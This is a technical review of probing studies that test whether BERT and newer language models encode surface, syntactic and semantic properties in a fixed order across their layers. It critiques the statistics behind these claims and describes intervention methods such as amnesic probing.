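| Depth of the parse tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 2, 5–6 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 6–9 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 9–12 |
| Tense of the main verb | semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 5–12 |
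| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 6–10 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 4–9 |
| Noun or verb replaced at random | semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 11–12 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 9–10 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT has surface features in its lower layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. The two surface tasks do peak lower than the others. But the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic tasks also peak at one of those layers.

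Reporting a single best layer also overstates how certain the result is. SentEval has 10,000 test sentences per task, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points, before counting variation between training runs. For tense, layers 6 to 11 differ by at most 0.3 points. The highest of many similar scores also tends to be an overestimate. If 12 layers were equally good and had independent standard errors of 0.4 points, the highest score would be about 0.65 points too high on average.

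The choice of vector affects these curves too. Jawahar and colleagues represented each sentence by the vector of the marker that BERT's tokeniser puts at the start of every input. At layer 0 this vector is the same for every sentence, so the curves partly show when attention brings information to the marker. Accuracy at identifying which word a sentence contains rises from 24.9% at layer 1 to 65.0% at layer 2, although the words' own vectors already identify them at layer 0.

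Jawahar and colleagues also reported how far each layer of the trained model outperformed the same layer of an untrained BERT. Ranking layers by that difference would move the best layer for the subject's number from 6 to 9, and the best layer for the object's number from 7 to 1. The second shift is probably an accident. The untrained model scored 50.4% on the object task at layer 1, no better than guessing, but 63.5% at layer 2, so the layer 1 probe may have failed to train. Retraining that probe with other seeds would show whether it had.

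Another experiment varied difficulty within one task. The probe had to predict whether a hidden verb was singular or plural when nouns of the opposite number stood between the verb and its subject.

| Intervening nouns | Accuracy at layer 4 (%) | Best layer | Accuracy at best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4 | 8 | 95.7 |
| 1 | 53.0 | 8 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 8 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 29.1 | 9 | 50.3 |
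| 4 | 30.1 | 9 | 48.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues took this as evidence that BERT needs deeper layers to link words that are far apart. The best layer is nearly the same for easy and hard cases, so the support comes from scores on the hard cases rising more between layer 4 and the best layer. Scores far below 50% suggest that probes on the lower layers follow a nearby noun instead of the subject. Even at the best layers, scores on the hardest cases only reach about the level of guessing.

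### Ranking the tasks again

Niu and colleagues tested the claimed order of the ten tasks with Kendall's rank correlation. They numbered the categories 1 for surface, 2 for syntactic and 3 for semantic, and compared these numbers with the best layers. The correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n - t_1)(n - t_2)}}$$

where $C$ is the number of task pairs in the expected order, $D$ is the number in the reverse order, $n$ is the number of all pairs, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of pairs that tie in category and in best layer.

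The correlation is 0.596 with all ten tasks but falls to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. Of the 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, eight are in the expected order, three are reversed and four tie. Niu and colleagues also required each task to have its own layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. The correlations then fell to 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them. This version deserves less weight because there is no reason a layer should encode only one property.

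A correlation from eight tasks is hard to judge without knowing what chance would produce. There are 56 ways to label three of the eight tasks syntactic and the rest semantic, and 20 of them give a correlation of at least 0.269. The table also shows this calculation for other choices of tasks and labels.

| Tasks and labels | Correlation | Share of relabellings that do as well |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 0.596 | 2% |
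| Without the surface tasks | 0.269 | 36% |
| Also without the number of the subject | 0.49 | 20% |
| Without the surface tasks, with tense and number called syntactic | 0.60 | 11% |

Both alternatives in the last two rows are well justified. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, left out the subject task because they found significant errors in its labels. Niu and colleagues agree with one of their reviewers that tense and number are arguably syntactic. With so few tasks, one doubtful label can nearly double the correlation. The re-analysis by Niu and colleagues shows that these data provide little evidence for an order between syntax and semantics, but it doesn't show that no such order exists.

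The contrast between surface tasks and the rest is better supported. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) probes newer models with SentEval tasks and sorts the tasks only into "surface-level" and "higher-order". The BERT scores don't justify a much finer division.

### Layer numbers as quantities

In the edge-probing results, pipeline order has a correlation of 0.93 with the expected layer (p = 0.0005). Niu and colleagues don't accept this as evidence for a pipeline because they regard the expected layer as a statistical fallacy. They argue that layer numbers are ordinal data, which show which layer comes first but don't measure equal steps of processing, so averaging them makes no sense.

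The order of two tasks can depend on how their layers are averaged and scaled. In an invented example, task A makes 60% of its gain at layer 1 and 40% at layer 11, while task B makes all of its gain at layer 4. The expected layer, which is the average weighted by gain, is 5 for A and 4 for B, so A seems to come later. By the median, A comes earlier, because most of its gain is at layer 1. A scale that counted the upper layers as smaller steps could also reverse the order of the averages without changing the order of the layers.

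Despite this objection, an average layer is meaningful because the number of blocks a vector has passed through is a real quantity, as long as the reader remembers that one block may do much more than another. Researchers can also avoid the problem by plotting, for each task, the cumulative share of the total gain at each layer. If one task's curve is never below another's, the first task has the lower expected layer under every numbering that keeps the layers in order. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B, the order depends on the numbering.

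More seriously, tasks later in the pipeline also spread their gains more evenly across the layers. Niu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.869 between pipeline order and how far the gains depart from an even spread. Perfectly even gains over 24 layers give an expected layer of 12.5, while gains mostly at layer 1 give a low expected layer. The expected layers could therefore follow the classical order because semantic information is more dispersed, rather than because BERT adds it after syntax. Niu and colleagues consider the data equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

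To avoid averaging layer numbers, they ranked the 24 gains for each task and measured how steadily the gains declined with depth. A high value on this measure means the largest gains come in the early layers.

| Task | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Entity types | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
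| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

By this measure, coreference comes slightly earlier than constituents, which contradicts the pipeline. But the values overall still correlate with pipeline order at −0.793 (p = 0.02). Niu and colleagues note that this is weaker than the −0.869 for dispersion, though eight tasks are too few to reliably distinguish two correlations that close.

The measurements behind the table are also weak. Tenney and colleagues published the gains only as histograms without numbers, so Niu and colleagues had to judge the ranks from the heights of the bars, many of which are tiny. They also numbered the tasks in pipeline order and used Pearson's correlation, which treats ordinal positions as quantities, a practice they criticise. Their list puts proto-roles and relations after coreference, but neither task is in the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues described.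 Without those two tasks, the centre of gravity also fits the pipeline order well.

### GridLoc

Niu and colleagues then built a probe of their own, GridLoc, which learns how much to rely on each token as well as each layer. Tenney and colleagues' mixing weights are the same for every sentence, whereas GridLoc calculates new weights for each one. At every layer $\ell$, a small recurrent network reads the token vectors and produces a weight for each token $t$. The probe uses these to average the layer's vectors:

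$$a^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(w_{\text{token}} \cdot \text{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\big), \qquad r^{(\ell)} = \sum_t a_t^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

It then weights the layers in the same way and passes the result to a classifier:

$$b = \text{softmax}\big(w_{\text{layer}} \cdot [r^{(0)}, \dots, r^{(L)}]\big), \qquad r = \sum_\ell b_\ell\, r^{(\ell)}$$

Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the ten SentEval tasks with 20 random seeds each and saved the weights after each of 30 passes through the training data. The correlation between the layer with the highest weight and the three task categories was 0.503, but it fell to 0.134 when the surface tasks were left out.

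The layer weights were unstable. For swapped neighbouring words, the favoured layer varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another. One seed also produced a group of sentences whose favoured layer was 12, which the other did not. In a run on replaced words, the weights took about 15 passes to stabilise.

Token positions were steadier. In most sentences GridLoc favoured the same token at every layer, usually one obviously connected to the task, such as the swapped words, the verb's tense ending or the conjunction between two clauses. The exception was tree depth, where the probe favoured prepositions at low layers (3.2 on average) and nouns at higher ones (7.3). Niu and colleagues concluded that BERT has linguistic structure, but layers alone don't describe it well.

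Mohebbi and colleagues had reached a similar result about which tokens matter, using gradients instead of attention weights. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all tokens except the starting marker, trained a probe on the average, and used the probe's gradient to calculate how much each token contributed to the correct answer. Swapped words and verb endings were again among the most important tokens. For sentence length, GridLoc favoured the starting marker, while the gradient method identified the full stop and the end marker as important. The gradient method could not have identified the starting marker because the average left it out.

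The instability across layers is weaker evidence against a pipeline than it seems. Neighbouring layers share most of their information, so two probes can rely on different layers and perform equally well, even if BERT always adds the property in the same layer. Tokens are less interchangeable, because a sentence may contain only one verb or one pair of swapped words for the probe to find. This may explain part of the difference in stability between layers and tokens. The paper also relies mainly on heat maps of example sentences to show that token positions are stable, and gives no measure to compare with the standard deviations for layers.

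GridLoc's layer weights also have the vector-length problem, although it is limited because BERT's vectors are fairly even in length. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights measure importance at all. Niu and colleagues cite *Is Attention Interpretable?*, by Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, to support using them, while Mohebbi and colleagues cite it as a reason not to.

The test of order is also weaker than the repeated runs make it look. Niu and colleagues call their correlations more robust because they have 600 data points per task, but each training run supplies 30 of those points, including some from passes before the weights had settled. More seeds can locate each task more precisely, but there are still only ten tasks to put in order.

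### Chance, seeds and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing probe results against networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for how many it tested.

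In the proposed test, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on $B$ randomised copies of the model and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies of BERT-base and 500 sentences, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks at tagging parts of speech. At classifying the sentiment of film reviews, every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of it is available from the word embeddings and is preserved when they pass through random layers.

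This test suits claims about whether training added something at a layer, but using it to test the order of layers requires care. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, but a standard correction for testing 12 layers requires 0.0042, which takes at least 239 copies. Also, a significant result at layer 6 and a nonsignificant one at layer 10 don't show that layer 6 is better than layer 10. Showing that requires testing the difference between the two layers directly.

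Repeating the training with different seeds measures a different uncertainty, the variation between runs. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, probes on one model scored 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 with three seeds. All the scores in that comparison are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of only 48 items. The sampling error on 48 items is about 0.07, as large as the variation between those seeds, so adding seeds without adding test items would leave much of the uncertainty.

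Three seeds are too few to establish even the direction of a small difference. If two layers were equally good, the same one would score higher on all three seeds a quarter of the time. With six seeds, this would happen about 3% of the time. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) therefore describes its three-seed comparisons as directional evidence. One of its comparisons between models at the last layer gave differences of +0.098, +0.001 and −0.020 across the three seeds.

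Retraining the probe with different seeds doesn't show whether another BERT would have the same order of layers. To study that, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), including Tenney, Das and Pavlick, trained 25 versions of BERT-base with different initial weights and orders of training data in *The MultiBERTs*. The paper also introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly samples both models and test examples with replacement and recalculates the result each time to obtain an interval.

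For a claim of order, the quantity to resample is the difference between two tasks within each model:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\bar{E}_{\text{coref}}(s_j) - \bar{E}_{\text{POS}}(s_j)\right]$$

where $s_j$ is one of $n$ trained models. If the interval for $\delta$ is entirely above zero, coreference reliably has the higher expected layer. Taking the difference within each model matters because a model that develops everything late would otherwise add noise to both averages. Sellam and colleagues proved their method for scores that average over test examples, such as accuracy, and conjecture that it also works for smoother functions of the data. An expected layer should qualify unless the total gain is close to zero. A peak layer is riskier, since it can jump from 6 to 11 when two scores change by a tenth of a point.

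Reporting an interval for a peak layer is still better than reporting the peak alone. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which probes for errors in generated references, gives 95% intervals for the peak layer of each field. It also reports correlations between layer number and probe score of 0.763 for DOIs (p < 10⁻⁶) and −0.516 for years. The p-values for these correlations are probably too small, because the usual calculation treats layers as independent observations, while the residual stream makes neighbouring layers similar.

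### An order fixed in advance

A researcher who tries several summaries and baselines can usually find one that gives a tidy order. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the tasks, their expected order and the summary before looking at the scores. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a related safeguard: it chooses a layer on two seeds and reports the score on a third, repeating this so that each seed is left out once. Chance variation in one seed therefore can't affect both the choice of layer and its reported score. The paper also discloses that it chose its main setting after examining the results, so that part is best treated as exploratory.

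The classical pipeline existed long before BERT, so its order wasn't invented to fit the probes. Ranking the pipeline's six tasks by expected layer gives the order that Tenney and colleagues list, except for one swap of neighbours, dependencies and entity types. Only six of the 720 possible orders (0.8%) are at least that close. Ranking the tasks by centre of gravity gives an order that differs by two swaps of neighbours, and 20 orders (2.8%) are at least that close. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall order, even though the exact positions of parts of speech and constituents are uncertain. The calculation doesn't show whether the cause is linguistic level, the distance between the spans or the dispersion of the gains.

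To separate such explanations, a study needs predictions that can turn out to be wrong. *Derivational Probing* made such predictions with its three rival orders. It reported standard deviations over five seeds, but these measure only the variation from training the probes, because it used one released version of each model. Researchers could test the pipeline more rigorously by predicting which tasks should come first when their spans are equally far apart, repeating the measurement on several trained models, and publishing every layer's score for every seed. Others could then check whether the cumulative curves cross without estimating bar heights.

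## Repeating the measurement on other models

Retraining BERT with new seeds can show whether linguistic properties appear in a consistent order across its layers, but testing whether that order holds more widely requires other models. Models may share an order, such as parts of speech before coreference, or a location, such as syntax about 60% of the way up, and either can hold without the other.

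Suppose a 12-layer model peaks at layer 2 for parts of speech, layer 6 for syntax and layer 9 for coreference, while a 32-layer model peaks at layers 3, 8 and 12. The order is the same, but the peaks fall at 17%, 50% and 75% of the depth in the first model and at 9%, 25% and 38% in the second. Someone who used the first model's relative depths to choose a syntax layer in the second would pick layer 16 instead of layer 8.

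### Dutch and multilingual BERT

Wietse de Vries and colleagues tested the BERT map on Dutch in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* They compared BERTje, a BERT trained on Dutch, with multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Both have 12 layers, so their layer numbers are comparable. The probes predicted parts of speech, dependency labels, entity types and coreference, using six datasets. For each layer, the researchers trained one probe on that layer alone and another on a mixture of that layer and all the lower ones.

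The mixing weights peaked in layers 5 to 9 and then fell. BERTje's tasks came in roughly the order that Tenney and colleagues had reported for English. Multilingual BERT, which has the same architecture, had a similar order, but its weights always peaked at a lower layer than BERTje's.

De Vries and colleagues suggest that multilingual BERT has to start turning its vectors back into tokens earlier because of its large vocabulary and variety of languages. This is a guess, since the comparison includes only one model of each kind and the two models also differ in training text. The dataset is a less likely explanation, because the weights for parts of speech and dependencies had mostly the same shape on Wikipedia articles as on a news dataset with about two and a half times as many training words.

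The change in accuracy from layer to layer depended on the part of speech, which a single peak for all words does not show. In one dataset, all 26 single-layer probes, 13 for each model, tagged the same 85% of the test words correctly. The differences between layers therefore came from the other 1,720 words. Among these, accuracy on closed classes such as determiners improved until about layer 6 and then stayed level. Accuracy on verbs kept improving for more layers than accuracy on nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the upper layers. Probes on multilingual BERT tagged one instance of "maar" ("but") correctly in the lowest and highest layers but tagged it as an adverb in layers 3 to 7.

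### Three training objectives

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Mohsen Fayyaz and colleagues compared the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, XLNet by predicting words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA by detecting which words another model has replaced. For each of five edge-probing tasks, the table gives the layer with the highest compression in each model, based on the paper's scores for every layer.

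| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Entity types | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Semantic roles | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Relations | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Coreference | 9 | 9 | 10 |

All three models agree on the order of only four of the ten pairs of tasks. Semantic roles peak before dependencies, relations and coreference, and dependencies peak before coreference. Coreference peaks late, as the classical pipeline predicts, but semantic roles and dependencies peak in the reverse of the pipeline's order. That reversal depends on small differences. In BERT, compression for semantic roles is 13.94 at layer 7 and 13.88 at layer 8, where dependencies peak. XLNet's late peak for coreference also depends on a small difference, with compression of 3.92 at layer 5 and 3.97 at layer 9.

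Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet concentrates linguistic information in earlier layers than BERT does and that ELECTRA concentrates it in deeper ones. Their scores support the first claim better than the second. XLNet's centre of gravity, calculated from compression, is 0.2 to 0.5 layers below BERT's on all five tasks. ELECTRA's ranges from 0.2 layers below BERT's for entity types to 0.3 above it for coreference.

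They attribute the differences to the training objectives. BERT and XLNet have to recover words at the output, which may push linguistic information out of the top layers, while ELECTRA has to detect replaced words, which requires more context. For dependencies, compression falls from its peak to the top layer by 49% in XLNet, 27% in BERT and 16% in ELECTRA, as this explanation predicts. But for entity types it falls by 30%, 7% and 16%, so ELECTRA loses more than BERT. XLNet also has a different architecture, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective.

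*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025), a review of 160 studies, describes a similar case. Most of the studies that locate syntax in BERT place it in the middle or middle-to-upper layers. For multilingual BERT, one study found morphology and syntax easiest to read at layer 6 across 13 languages, and another favoured layers 7 and 8. But in mBART, a multilingual model with a different training objective, syntax was easiest to read at layers 11 and 12. The same study found the usual pattern in multilingual BERT, so the probing method is unlikely to explain the difference. The review warns against treating any of these locations as universal.

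Further training can also change a model's layer map. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned their three models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them again. At layer 12, compression for dependencies fell from 7.26 to 3.08 in XLNet, but only from 11.06 to 9.76 in BERT. A researcher working with a fine-tuned model should therefore probe that model instead of relying on a map of the original, especially for the top layers.

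### Relative depth

Researchers usually compare models with different numbers of layers by relative depth. Layer 8, for example, is 67% of the way up a 12-layer model but 25% of the way up a 32-layer one. To compare whole curves, a researcher can interpolate each model's scores at the same relative depths, such as every 5%, and then correlate them. The model with fewer layers still limits the precision. One layer is 8.3 percentage points in a 12-layer model and 2.1 in a 48-layer one, so a five-point gap between the two may only reflect the wider spacing of layers in the 12-layer model.

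Relative depth is the right scale only if deeper models spread the same processing over more layers, and the evidence for this is mixed. Hewitt and Manning found syntactic peaks about 60% of the way up both sizes of BERT, which fits this idea well. But Vigneaux and colleagues found that the decoders GPT-2 and GPT-J both peaked in layer 8, even though GPT-J has more than twice as many layers. Reporting both the layer number and the relative depth lets readers check which scale fits better.

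In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) used relative depth to compare 31 models. They found the directions in which each layer's vectors vary most, treated the sequence of layers as a path, and located its sharpest bend. The first two groups in the table are embedders, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search.

| Models | Number | Average relative depth of the sharpest bend |
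|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedders | 13 | 56% |
| Decoder embedders | 12 | 89% |
| General-purpose decoders | 6 | 78% |

Both groups of decoders bend later than the encoders. The gap between the two decoder groups suggests that architecture isn't the only influence, since embedders have extra training for comparing texts. However, six general-purpose models are a small sample. The measure describes the geometry of the vectors and uses no linguistic labels. A bend at 78% shows that the vectors' main directions change there, which could happen without any change in how well syntax can be predicted with a probe.

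### Word meaning in Llama 2

The best decoder layer for reading word meaning can depend heavily on which token's vector the researcher uses. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Liu and colleagues (2024), who found word meaning easiest to read around layers 6 to 8 of Llama 2's 32. In encoders, later layers usually work better.

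The test was to decide whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Liu and colleagues answered "yes" if the cosine similarity between the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold, rather than training a classifier. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Model and vector | Best layer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the word in its sentence | 12 | 62.9 |
| Llama 2, the word in a second copy of the sentence | 7 | 68.4 |
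| Llama 2, the end of a request for the word's meaning | 20 | 69.2 |
| BERT-large, the word in its sentence | 22 | 71.0 |

The first row puts the decoder at a disadvantage, because in "the bank of the river" the word that clarifies "bank", "river", comes after it. Repeating the sentence solves this, since the second "bank" can use the whole first copy. The repetition raised accuracy by 5.5 points and moved the best layer from 12 to 7.

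The third row uses the final colon of a prompt that ends "means in one word:", where the model is about to answer. The best layer for this token is 20. Its accuracy is within a point of the repeated sentence's, and the standard error with 1,400 test pairs is about 1.2 points, so neither is clearly more accurate. Word meaning in Llama 2 can therefore reasonably be placed at layer 7 or layer 20, depending on the token.

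The usual explanation is that a decoder must eventually predict the next word from its vector at "bank", so information about what follows replaces information about "bank". The results for the vector just before the second "bank", from which the model predicts that word, support this. That vector distinguished the meanings steadily better with depth, while the vector at "bank" itself improved and then declined. BERT predicts a hidden word at that word's own position, so it has less need to discard the meaning.

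Decoders of very different sizes seem to show a decline towards the final layers. Marques and colleagues report that Scott and colleagues (2026) studied ambiguous words in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for a word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and came back together by the final layers, even though the models' predictions continued to diverge. Comparing only the final vectors at the ambiguous word would therefore understate how well these models separate the senses.

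### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

The widest recent comparison is *Model Internal Sleuthing*, in which Michael Li and Nishant Subramani probed 25 models with 12 to 48 layers and up to 8 billion parameters. The models include BERT, GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The test sentences came from treebanks in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish, but only a few of the models could handle the languages other than English.

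Li and Subramani probed for each word's lemma, or dictionary form, and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The lemma of both "walk" and "walked" is "walk". At every layer, they trained a linear probe and a small network with 64 hidden units on the vector of the word's last piece.

In English, the linear probe's accuracy on lemmas started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth in every model, most steeply in DeBERTa-v3-large, from 0.9 to 0.3. In Turkish it fell from 0.95 to 0.25, and in Russian it ended between 0.6 and 0.8. Accuracy on inflection, by contrast, stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at all layers in most languages and between 0.85 and 0.92 in Turkish.

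The small network's accuracy on lemmas fell less than the linear probe's, so some of the decline reflects a change in how the information is encoded rather than a loss of information. The decline is also not always steady. In the models that Rizwan and colleagues probed, word identity partly recovered after the middle layers.

The contrast is probably wider because there are thousands of possible lemmas but only a few inflections. The same amount of noise in a vector should therefore cause many more errors on lemmas. Rare words were the hardest to identify, which also affects lemmas more. So the drop from 0.95 to 0.25 on lemmas, with no drop on inflections, doesn't measure how much more information the model has lost about lemmas.

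The flat curve for inflection also doesn't show that every layer processes inflection. The last piece of a word often contains its ending, so even the word embedding can reveal that "walked" is in the past tense, and the residual stream can carry this information to later layers. Li and Subramani got lower scores from attention outputs alone, as described earlier, which fits this explanation.

Base models and their versions trained to follow instructions had similar curves. Li and Subramani also probed OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B at successive points in training and found that the patterns appeared early. Model size and later training therefore seem to matter less for these two properties than they might for others.

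An October 2025 version of the paper, titled "Echoes of BERT", claimed in its abstract that newer models follow a pipeline-like order over eight tasks. The current version reports results only for lemmas and inflection, so those results can't confirm the order from parts of speech to coreference.

### Why selectivity is near zero for word identity

Li and Subramani also trained probes on control tasks. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lemmas. The near-zero result follows almost automatically from the control task, so it does not show that the probes had only memorised the lemmas. The control gives each word form one fixed random label, as in these invented examples.

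| Word form | Lemma | Control label for lemma | Inflection | Control label for inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | walk | river | past | plural |
| jumped | jump | table | past | comparative |
| rivers | river | jump | plural | past |

For inflection, the real task has a pattern that the control lacks. A probe can learn one direction for the past tense and apply it to "walked", "jumped" and verbs it has never seen. For lemmas, the real labels are nearly as arbitrary as the random ones, so with either set the probe has to memorise the label for each word form.

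Suppose a probe recognises the form of 95% of the test words at layer 1 and 60% at layer 20. It will score about 95% on both the real lemma task and the control at layer 1, and about 60% on both at layer 20. Selectivity is then about zero at both layers, although word identity is much harder to read at layer 20. Only a few cases can separate the real task from the control, such as different forms of one lemma, or a form like "saw", which may be the past tense of "see" or the name of the tool.

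Selectivity therefore doesn't show where word identity is encoded, and the accuracy curve is better evidence. A more useful control would be to train the probe on some forms of a lemma, such as "walk" and "walks", and test it on "walked". A high score would show that the vectors group the forms of a word together, because the probe couldn't achieve it by memorising individual forms.

For inflection, selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 is good evidence that the probes found a general pattern. It is weaker evidence that the pattern is equally strong at every layer, because selectivity can also rise just because word forms become harder to recognise, as the comparison of ELMo's layers showed.

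### Syntax and semantics in newer decoders

The largest body of evidence concerns syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. Of these, 56 used probes and reported which layers syntax was easiest to read from. They most often named the middle layers, though they typically described syntax as stronger there, not as absent from other layers.

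These 56 studies overlap too much to count as 56 independent tests. BERT accounts for 30% of all the results in the review, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Only 13% of the articles compare encoders with decoders, and 69% cover English alone. Graichen and colleagues also note that studies define "middle" and "upper" layers differently, so two studies that both report "middle" layers may mean different depths. Layer 8 of 12, for example, could reasonably be called either.

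The measured location of syntax can vary even within one decoder, such as GPT-2. According to Li and Subramani, He and colleagues (2024) used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found that GPT-2 captures syntactic structure in the first third of its layers. The structural probes of Vigneaux and colleagues performed best nearly two-thirds of the way up GPT-2-base. The two results are compatible, because telling a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one may require much less information than a full parse tree, but neither identifies a single syntactic layer in GPT-2.

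Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) examined a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same syntactic structure, and separately those of sentences with the same meaning. Subtracting the first average from a sentence's vector strongly changed its similarity to sentences with matching syntax, and subtracting the second did the same for sentences with matching meaning. Syntax and meaning had different profiles across the layers and were partly separable. Different profiles are necessary for a pipeline but not sufficient, because two curves can differ in shape without either property coming first.

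Tikhomirova and Wulff's comparison of encoders and decoders is closer to a direct test of a shared order. It found moderate agreement, but it covered only features of individual words, not parsing or coreference. Coreference is the largest gap, because its late position is among the most secure results for BERT, yet Graichen and colleagues found that coreference and related phenomena had received very little attention. A convincing test would run the same probes for parts of speech, dependencies and coreference on decoders of several sizes, using sentences in which the earlier words are enough to determine the answer. Otherwise coreference could seem to appear late, or not at all, because the decoder had not yet read the relevant words.

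## Checking whether the model uses what the probe finds

Running the same probes on more models can show how widely an order of layers holds, but it can't show that any of the models uses the information the probes find. Showing that requires an intervention, such as removing the property from the vectors.

### Why a readable property may be idle

Training puts little pressure on a model to discard harmless information, such as a verb's tense picked up from the word embeddings. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which a given property could not help. For tense, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built two more datasets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular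 objects. They then trained one network on each restricted dataset and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, and probed both for the property. The table gives probe accuracy for an LSTM that averages its word vectors. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
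| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes did almost equally well on both networks. Memorised words can't explain this, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not carry it in the probe's training sentences. However, some present-tense sentences probably remained in the "past" data, because the rules for identifying tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time.

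Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of network on the full dataset starting from random embeddings, accuracy on tense was 61.4%, compared with 82.5% for pretrained embeddings. None of these networks was a transformer, but transformers also have word embeddings, and their residual stream makes it even easier to pass unused information to higher layers.

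### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT-base's vectors and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. The first step is to train a linear probe. For a property with two labels, the probe relies on a single direction $\theta$, and the researcher subtracts the part of each vector that lies along it:

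$$h' = h - \frac{\theta \cdot h}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\,\theta$$

Removing the probe's direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). A new probe can usually still find traces of the property in other directions, so the researcher trains one on the altered vectors, removes its directions too, and repeats this until a probe is barely more accurate than always choosing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The model then continues its computation from the altered vectors.

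Removing almost anything from a vector can hurt the model, so the main control removes the same number of random directions. A second control gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains its output step. If word prediction recovers, losing the property can explain the damage.

The table shows the results for the top layer. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

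| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

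Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that a probe can find but the model doesn't use. A probe can read them from the top layer, but removing them there doesn't hurt the model's performance. The model does seem to use parts of speech and entity types, since removing them hurts performance much more than removing random directions.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that dependency labels are important for word prediction. To remove the labels, they removed 738 directions from BERT-base's vectors, which have only 768 numbers. Removing that many destroys nearly all the information in the vectors, whichever directions are chosen. When the researchers masked the words to be predicted, prediction accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed dependency labels or the same number of random directions.

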